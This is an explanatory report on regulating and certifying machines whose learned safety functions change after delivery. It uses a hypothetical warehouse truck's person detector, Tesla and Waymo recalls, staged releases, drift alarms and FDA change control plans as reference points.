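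Under the guidance, an accident counts against a machine if the cause was its design, a foreseeable operator error or poor maintenance instructions. Accidents caused by misuse that involves removing the manufacturer's safety measures are excluded. If staff switch off the truck's detector because it keeps stopping for sacks of flour, and the truck then hits someone, the accident might not count against the truck, even though a bad detector led to it.

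A zero in these tables can mean either no accidents or no data, and member states have to explain which. Nine of them had still sent nothing by November 2025, four months after the deadline, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* by CECE, the European association of construction equipment makers.

The European Commission has hired a contractor, CSIL, to study accidents with high-risk machinery. CSIL combines national figures with labour surveys, interviews, and questionnaires to manufacturers and notified bodies. According to the Commission's minutes of April 2026, the national data were inconsistent and limited in detail. Participants at the meeting urged CSIL to establish whether the machine itself was at fault in each accident. The Commission planned to present the results at the expert group's next meeting, provisionally set for 22 October 2026. The study is meant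 to show which kinds of machine are becoming more dangerous, so even excellent results would not show whether a particular update made a truck less safe.

### An update that made cars brake for no reason

Road vehicles are better documented, because US manufacturers have to explain safety recalls in public reports. The two cases here involve batch updates, so they don't show what happens when a machine learns in service. They do show how hard it can be to find the cause of a fault when software changes.

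Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to drivers in a limited early-access programme. The next morning, the drivers began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking or restored an earlier version. Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault by that evening and began to release a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault, and of no crashes.

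The update had disrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could produce negative speeds for other vehicles, which triggered the brakes.

The learned networks produced the wrong output, but their training was not the cause. An investigator who had only the networks' outputs would probably have blamed the wrong part. A scenario test that began with the vehicle already out of standby would have missed the fault, so the truck's manufacturer should start some of its tests from standby.

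Tesla's emergency measure would not suit the truck. The driver of a car without automatic emergency braking can still brake, but the truck has no driver, so without its person detector it has to stay parked unless another safeguard can protect everyone.

### A fix that may not have been enough

Waymo's driverless taxis had a fault that took longer to deal with. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early.

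| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that introduced the fault; most cars received it in mid-September |
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case |
| October 2025 | Engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found a cause |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installed a fix in stages |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
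| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| November 2026 | The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the original fault. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a bus and drove on to clear the road. The change to the prediction software had made the older feature dangerous, much as a new route from the truck's planner could take the detector into an unlit loading bay.

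Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025), refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented in that city alone. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and issue a ticket, so a count of citations can easily be too low.

The January incident looked like the earlier ones but had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes it in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Without a record of this exchange, the incident could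 have looked like a return of the August fault.

NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the software fix. This is a good reason to investigate, but NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

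Even if most incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA's query came almost a year afterwards. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months and 30 in the following twelve. Three quarters of them would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved, from 5 to 2.5. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses in each period.

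### Running a new version silently

In *silent running*, a new detector processes the trucks' camera images while the old one still controls the brakes. The manufacturer records both detectors' outputs and compares them.

Ten trucks have about 19,000 encounters with people in a week. If the two versions give different results for 1% of them, someone has to check about 190 recordings, which takes about three hours at a minute each. The check can show which people the new version would have missed, but not those whom both versions miss. To find those, the manufacturer also needs a laser scanner or a random sample of recordings in which neither version detected anyone.

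Silent running can also make a slow detector look better than it is. Suppose the old version reports a picker at 4 metres and the new one needs another 1.5 seconds. If the new version were in control, the truck would travel 3 metres at full speed in that time, and the new version would report the picker at 1 metre. During silent running, the old version has already triggered the brakes, so the truck travels only 2.5 metres and the new version reports the picker at 1.5 metres. The manufacturer should therefore record the delay between the two reports and calculate where the truck would have been without the old version's braking.

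A silent version does not change what the truck does, so nobody on the warehouse floor reacts to the new detector until it controls the brakes. If it then stops the truck earlier and more reliably, pickers may start to walk in front of the truck without looking. If it causes more false stops, they may look for a way to switch the detector off.

Silent running works even less well for the planner. The manufacturer can check whether a proposed route is on the approved map, but it cannot measure the journey time or count the people on a route that the truck never takes.

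### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the new version controls a few machines first, then more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo installed its fix in stages, and Tesla's faulty update reached only its early-access group.

Tesla's figures also show how large a first group may have to be. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If each came from a different car, a trial of ten cars over the same period would have had a 97% chance of producing no reports. Tesla would have needed about 900 cars for a 95% chance of at least one report.

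A manufacturer with only a few trucks has to wait longer at each stage of a release. Suppose that after a bad update a truck fails to detect 1 person in 2,000, and a laser scanner protects those people and records each miss. One truck has about 1,900 encounters with people in a week, which gives a 62% chance of at least one recorded miss. If four trucks then run the new version for a week, the chance for that week is 98%. The manufacturer should set the length of each stage by the number of encounters, and write down in advance what would stop the release.

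The choice of trucks also matters. If the first truck works only day shifts in bright aisles, a week without a problem is no evidence of how it performs in dim light. If it runs around the clock, it may never come out of standby, which is when Tesla's fault occurred.

People near the first trucks are still taking part in a test, so the trucks need a fixed safeguard such as the scanner. If a planner changes every night, the manufacturer would have to hold back each change for a week or more, which makes in-service learning almost the same as batch updates.

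### Near misses

Waymo found its fault without a collision by monitoring how often its cars passed school buses. Such measurements are called *leading indicators* because they can reveal a growing danger before anyone gets hurt.

Near-miss records help because near misses are much more common than injuries. Suppose the truck normally stops within half a metre of a person in 2 of every 1,000 encounters. Ten trucks would have about 38 such stops a week. If an update doubled the rate, the count would rise to about 77, a change far too large to be due to chance. If contact with a person happens once in a million encounters, the same ten trucks have one contact a year on average, and it would take years to notice that the rate had doubled.

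But counting close stops can also mislead. When the detector misses someone, the truck does not brake, so there is no close stop to count. The number may fall because the new version is safer or because it misses more people. A better indicator is the number of times the scanner records the truck passing within a metre of someone at more than walking pace, divided by the number of people the truck passes. Both numbers have to come from the scanner.

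Faults tend to come to light sooner when they bother someone. Tesla's drivers noticed sudden braking within hours, and the company began releasing a fix in two days. Waymo took 44 days from the first known case to get a fix into its first cars, and nobody was aboard the taxi in the January incident to complain. A picker who jumps out of the truck's way may carry on working without reporting it, so the manufacturer should make near misses easy to report and be suspicious if a busy site reports none.

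### Drift alarms

Drift alarms look for gradual decline. One common method, the cumulative sum chart, adds up small departures from normal that would not trigger an alarm individually. If $x_t$ is the number of late detections per 1,000 encounters in week $t$, the software calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Suppose the normal figure is 5, and the manufacturer sets $k$ at 7 and $h$ at 12. Over five weeks, the trucks record 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12 late detections per 1,000 encounters. The sum goes from 0 to 2, 5, 9 and 14, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week. A simple limit of 15 in any one week would not have triggered at all. The manufacturer has to fix $k$ when it releases the version, for the same reason that a monitor should not keep updating its own baseline.

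The alarm does not identify the cause, but comparing trucks can narrow it down:

| Where late detections rise | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| On one truck | A dirty lens or a camera knocked out of position | Clean and realign the camera, then repeat a standard test |
| On every truck at one site, whichever version it runs | Different lighting, clothing or layout | Visit the site |
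| On trucks with the new version at several sites | The update | Run the reference version on the same recordings |

This comparison depends on many trucks running the same version. If each truck's detector retrains itself, a decline on one truck could come from a dirty lens or from what its detector has learned, and no other truck runs the same model for comparison.

### Tracing an accident to a version

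If a truck hits someone, the manufacturer needs enough information to reconstruct what the truck did and repeat the decision with other versions.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the detector, planner and monitor, with all their settings | What was running |
| For each learning event: the time, the versions before and after, the data, and the checks that approved the change | When the behaviour began |
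| Camera, scanner and light readings from before and after the accident, on one clock | What the truck could have detected |
| Detector reports, chosen route, speed and brake commands | Which part went wrong |
| Standby, restarts, remote questions and answers, and manual overrides | Whether the cause was something other than the model |
| Working hours and encounters for each version | How often the problem occurs |

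The manufacturer also has to keep old versions in working order. Suppose the truck injures a picker in the loading bay on 14 March, after the warehouse owner has fitted lights there and an assessor has added the bay to the approved map. The truck has been running version 7 of the detector since 1 March, and the planner began to use the bay on the night of 12 March. Engineers replay the recordings and find that version 7 misses the picker, while version 6 detects the picker at 4.1 metres. They then restore the planner from 11 March and give it the same job, and it plans a different route. Both changes were necessary for the accident, so a report that blamed only the detector update would be incomplete.

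Replaying images on an office computer would not have reproduced Tesla's fault, which depended on two chips in a car that had just woken up. Engineers therefore need a spare truck with the same hardware, and logs of the state the real one was in. They may also need the data long after the accident, so the manufacturer should save everything related to an injury or near miss before the one-year legal minimum for keeping decision data runs out.

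Accident investigators outside the company also need a simple way to identify the version. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a machine that changes after delivery, the report should also include the software version and the time of the last learning event. The truck could display both as a short code for a supervisor to copy onto the accident form.

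## Decisions by regulators and certifiers

An approval is evidence of what an assessor accepted for one product under one standard. It is weaker evidence that the product is safe, because the assessor works largely from the manufacturer's own documents and tests, which outsiders rarely see.

### Certificates for learned safety functions

The certified product most like the truck's detector is NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when someone is in a danger zone. Its maker, Invanta, says in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that it is the first camera sensor of its kind with a functional safety certificate. LUIS, another manufacturer, advertises a certified deep-learning camera that detects people and objects. For comparison, the table also includes a camera guard for press brakes that the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified to conventional standards.

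| Product | Function | Standard | Certifier | Date | Frozen model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraSafe | Stops a machine when it detects a person | EN 61508, SIL 1 | Not named | Announced April 2025 | Not stated |
| LUIS EDGE AI camera | Detects people and objects in warning zones | GS-BAU-70 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pilz PSENvip | Guards a press brake | EN 61508, SIL 3, and others | TÜV SÜD | Valid until April 2029 | No learning mentioned |

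Searches in late 2026 found no machinery certificate for a safety function that learns in service. One may exist, since manufacturers don't have to publish their certificates. The two cameras with learned models probably keep those models frozen, because a company whose certified sensor retrained itself would have good reason to advertise it.

SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4. For a function in constant use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 3 fewer than one per 10 million. At SIL 1, ten trucks that work a combined 50,000 hours a year could have a dangerous failure every two years. Engineers calculate these rates mainly from hardware faults, such as a dead image sensor. For software, the standard prescribes development methods instead, so a SIL 1 certificate doesn't mean anyone has measured how often the camera misses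 a kneeling person.

The LUIS certificate is even weaker evidence for the truck, because GS-BAU-70 excludes driverless driving. The press-brake certificate shows how a certifier can require a frozen model without any special rule on AI. TÜV SÜD made the test report a mandatory part of the certificate, and the guard complies only while it meets the specifications in the report's current revision. If a report on a learned detector specified the model's fingerprint, every update to the model would fall outside the certificate until the certifier revised the report.

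Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, states in a white paper on person detection that technical and legal challenges prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. NeuraSafe's certificate suggests that this claim is slightly too broad, though only at the lowest level of the scale. Certifiers have had more than three years to consider the problem since Singer and Pöchgraber (2023) gave a talk at TÜV Austria, *AI CAM VISION*, on certifying deep-learning person detection.

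### What notified bodies say they examine

TÜV SÜD announced that it was the first notified body under the Machinery Regulation. It offers type-examination, full quality assurance and unit verification, in which it examines a single machine. Trucks that each learn something different could be examined individually this way, but each result would describe the truck only as it was on the day of the examination.

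According to the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machinery*, its certification arm, Dancert, reviews the risk assessment, design documents, calculations, test results and instruction manual, and tests or inspects a representative machine where relevant. Dancert's accreditation covers both categories of self-evolving safety systems. TÜV Rheinland's *New Machinery Regulation* (2025) mentions plausibility checks on cybersecurity documents and individual conformity assessments.

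None of these descriptions includes a minimum detection rate, a number of trials or a procedure for retrained models. They are partly advertisements, so the bodies may well have internal methods that they don't describe there. But Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor manufacturer ifm, report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic approach to assessing such systems, as they have for conventional software. The truck's manufacturer should therefore agree on the tests and pass marks with its notified body before it trains the detector. Otherwise it may not learn what the body considers sufficient until the work is done.

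### The American plan for changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this method the most developed external reference point for Europe.

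Congress created the legal basis for predetermined change control plans in December 2022. FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices with AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition. Both editions divide the plan into the same three parts.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Equivalent for the truck's detector |
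|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific, testable changes and how often they will happen | Retrain up to four times a year, on checked images from the same cameras, to reduce false stops for sacks |
| Modification protocol | How it will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Sealed recordings, detection at the required distance in every listed posture, a staged release and a rollback plan |
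| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer false stops, against the risk of ignoring kneeling pickers, which the kneeling tests should reveal |

The protocol is the longest part. In the 2024 edition, FDA staff list dozens of questions for it, including what triggers retraining, which subgroups are at high risk, and how developers will avoid learning too much about a test set if they reuse it. Other questions cover how developers will check that alarms still work after an update and when they will restore the previous version. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.

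One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the truck's problem with flour sacks. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that its detection rate stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the new model passes the planned tests, the manufacturer updates the instructions, informs users, records the change and releases it.

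In a second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this, because its plan contained no tests for prediction. Software that analyses skin lesions may be used with other smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but not with a thermal camera. By the same reasoning, adding an infrared camera to the truck would need new approval unless the plan already covered it.

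If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", for which it can seek seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

The law also limits the kind of gradual decline called bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, that version can become the reference instead.

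### An update to lung-scan software

The FDA authorised version 1 of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, with a change plan. In version 2 the manufacturer, IMVARIA, added a second model that also considers age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

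| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it classified correctly, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed either rate to fall by at most 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the detection rate ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed comfortably. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals in the table imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to version 2 would happen about 5% of the time, so this is decent evidence that version 2 is no worse but weak evidence that it is better.

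The comparison used the patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. This was fair to both versions, but it meant that the test data had been used before. That is not a great worry when a test set is used twice, but it would be if the same set were used for twenty updates.

IMVARIA also kept version 1 as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, 29 of the 300. A truck could likewise keep its old detector if a new one relied on an extra infrared camera. When that camera failed, the truck would return to the old detector and the old speed limit. An assessor would have to test both detectors and the switch between them.

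The 10-point margin would be far too wide for a warehouse truck. A detector that finds 99% of people misses 1,000 in 100,000 encounters. If an update lowered that rate to 89%, the detector would miss 11,000. Fibresolve assists a doctor who can order more tests, but nobody reviews the truck's decision before the truck reaches the picker.

### Few plans, and little evidence on automatic learning

Most manufacturers of medical AI don't use change plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 had a plan, or 5.4%. The researchers also checked what was reported about each plan:

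| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures may reflect how much manufacturers disclose more than how good their plans are. The FDA lets manufacturers leave trade secrets out of public summaries, so a plan without a reported impact assessment may still contain one. The counts also don't show whether devices with plans became safer. Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of plans a missed opportunity, but they could not identify why manufacturers don't use them more.

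The plans can in principle cover learning without human review. In the 2024 edition, the FDA said it would consider automatic updates case by case, advised manufacturers to set boundaries for them, and recommended early discussions because of the added complexity. In December 2024, however, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the US market were "locked". The 2025 edition does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning either, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026). The policy shows that a major regulator is willing to consider a device that learns autonomously, but it does not set a precedent for accepting one.

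Updates for particular sites are closer to ordinary practice. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a separate version. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer gives software that recommends ventilator settings extra training for patients with a certain disorder, then installs the new version only at the relevant sites. In a variant of that example, the manufacturer cannot use the planned standard for deciding which answers are correct, so the update no longer conforms to the plan. The truck's manufacturer could have the same problem if its protocol relied on a laser scanner to determine whether a person was present, because a site without scanners could not supply valid test data.

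Each separate version also needs its own evidence. If each detector must complete 2,995 encounters without a miss, twenty warehouses that each have their own detector need 59,900 encounters in total.

### What would work for machinery

The truck's manufacturer could adopt the three-part plan today. Nothing in machinery law prevents it from listing its changes, fixing the pass marks before training, comparing each version with the one originally assessed and naming the people most at risk. The plan would give an assessor a firm basis for checking the manufacturer's claim that an update was planned.

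The legal effect of a pre-approved change plan would not carry over to the Machinery Regulation. Under type-examination, the notified body still has to approve changes that may affect conformity, and the Regulation has no explicit procedure for approving a series of future models. Full quality assurance comes closest, because a manufacturer could make a change plan part of the quality system that the notified body approves and audits.

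The quality of the manufacturer's organisation also matters more in the American system. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's production methods or facilities break its quality rules. European type-examination has no equivalent audit, which is a serious weakness if the notified body is supposed to trust the manufacturer with later versions.

In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of patients, which gave researchers a good independent check on the diagnosis. Warehouses don't normally keep a comparable record of who walked past a truck. Unless the manufacturer creates one, an assessor has little basis for judging whether the truck meets the pass marks in the plan.

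### Aviation and the fixed model

Aviation regulators also treat learning in operation as a separate problem. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered models that developers train in advance and freeze, and left learning in operation for later. Pai notes that industry guidelines on certifying machine learning in aircraft were still in preparation in 2025.

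Pai points out that a fixed model makes the same error whenever it gets the same input, so an investigator can reproduce the error. This is less helpful for predicting the next encounter, because a truck's camera almost never records the same image twice.

Aviation has traditionally not assigned failure probabilities to software. Instead, developers follow a more rigorous process when a failure would have more severe effects. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a target failure probability for learned components. If a model kept learning in flight, both kinds of evidence would go out of date, because the reviewed development process would have ended before the latest learning began and the failure rate would have been measured on an earlier version of the model.

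### Frozen models or pre-approved change?

The best argument for requiring frozen models is that evidence about a model keeps accumulating instead of starting again with every update, and nobody has to predict the side effects of retraining. Freezing also avoids the conflict of interest that arises under a pre-approved plan, where the manufacturer tests each update, judges the results and decides whether to release it, often while customers are waiting.

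The best argument for pre-approved change is that freezing a model also preserves its faults. Suppose ten trucks encounter people a million times a year, and in 1,000 of those encounters their detector misses a person in a dark coat. The manufacturer has a corrected version ready, but a new approval would take 26 weeks, compared with three under a pre-approved protocol. During the extra 23 weeks, the old detector would miss people about 440 more times.

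Suppose there is a 5% chance that the corrected version is bad in some other way, that a bad version would cause 2,000 extra misses a year, and that the manufacturer would notice and withdraw it after four weeks. This risk adds about 8 expected misses, far below 440. But if a bad version missed an additional tenth of all people, the figure would rise to about 385, and most of the advantage would disappear. The protocol can therefore be worthwhile even if it allows some small losses, but it must be very good at catching disasters.

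This calculation leaves out a third choice, which is for the warehouse to slow the trucks down or keep them out of dim aisles while the notified body examines the correction. A manufacturer that knows its truck doesn't conform has to act even if its models must stay frozen. Temporary limits weaken the case for fast updates considerably, except where they disrupt work so much that staff would be tempted to ignore them.

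*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a November 2026 article on AI in European medical devices, describes how a frozen model also gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measurements change. Manufacturers often sell frozen models anyway because of the cost of a new assessment. The reform would introduce change plans in Europe, but only for changes that manufacturers can anticipate when they apply, which they often can't do for innovative devices.

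That objection is weaker for the truck than it first appears. The manufacturer could easily anticipate that some difficult condition would turn up, even if nobody anticipated the low sun through the dock door. It could plan to retrain on new images from the same cameras, taken in conditions already inside the operating envelope, and to add each new condition it discovers to the tests. Relying on the detector in glare would still require changing the envelope.

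On balance, pre-approval seems reasonable for batch updates of this narrow kind, with a fixed safeguard behind the detector and an outside body that sometimes repeats the tests. It doesn't work for a detector that learns every night, because there would be no time to run the protocol's physical tests.

### Whether assessors are ready

Locherer and colleagues point to a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components. The Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine these components, a promotional claim that also suggests capacity is limited. If a team needed three weeks to assess each detector update, it could handle about 17 a year, just enough for four manufacturers that each release updates quarterly.

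Even if there were enough assessors, they might lack the right skills. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines the standards that assessment bodies have to meet. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment bodies, but they write in a personal capacity. For most procedures, the preferred standard is the one for bodies that certify products. For full quality assurance, it is often the one for bodies that audit management systems, and auditors must also know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

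Product knowledge may not be enough to audit a learned detector. An expert on forklifts could still fail to notice that the test recordings come from the same aisles as the training images. Before choosing full quality assurance for such a detector, a manufacturer should ask who on the audit team has evaluated machine-learning models.

Jacobs and colleagues object more broadly to assessing AI through the existing laws for each type of product. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment. Lawmakers set the product categories according to each product's dangers, and adding AI can make a low-risk product more dangerous without changing its category. The researchers say the Machinery Regulation partly solves this, because it requires third-party assessment for self-evolving safety functions whatever machine they are in. That solution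 depends on a broad reading of "self-evolving", since a frozen detector built into a truck might otherwise escape third-party assessment.

They also object that several common procedures, including type-examination, do not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management or its monitoring after sale. The AI Act's own third-party procedure includes both. The 2026 amendment has since moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act they analysed, but it did not add these audits to type-examination, so their criticism still applies to a detector with four new versions a year.

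Other scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues object that private assessment bodies have contracts with the companies they assess. The Danish institute, for example, offers design advice and training on AI safety as well as certification. EU law prohibits notified bodies from doing consultancy work that could compromise their independence, so a manufacturer that wants both advice and certification should ask how the institute keeps them separate.

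There is little systematic evidence of what the people involved think, and nobody appears to have published a survey of notified-body staff about machines that learn. Motion and Mechatronics cites a survey by the software company QNX in which 66% of robotics developers reported that certification requirements had delayed their projects. The recommended remedy was to use certified components, which QNX sells. The article does not give the number of respondents, and the figure is not specific to machines that learn.

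Even in a good opinion survey, developers could reliably report that certification delayed them, but not whether the delay prevented an accident. Assessors could say which evidence they would accept, but that evidence might miss a dangerous fault. A more informative study would give twenty notified bodies the same technical file for a retrained detector, with a known fault hidden in the test data, and count how many find it.
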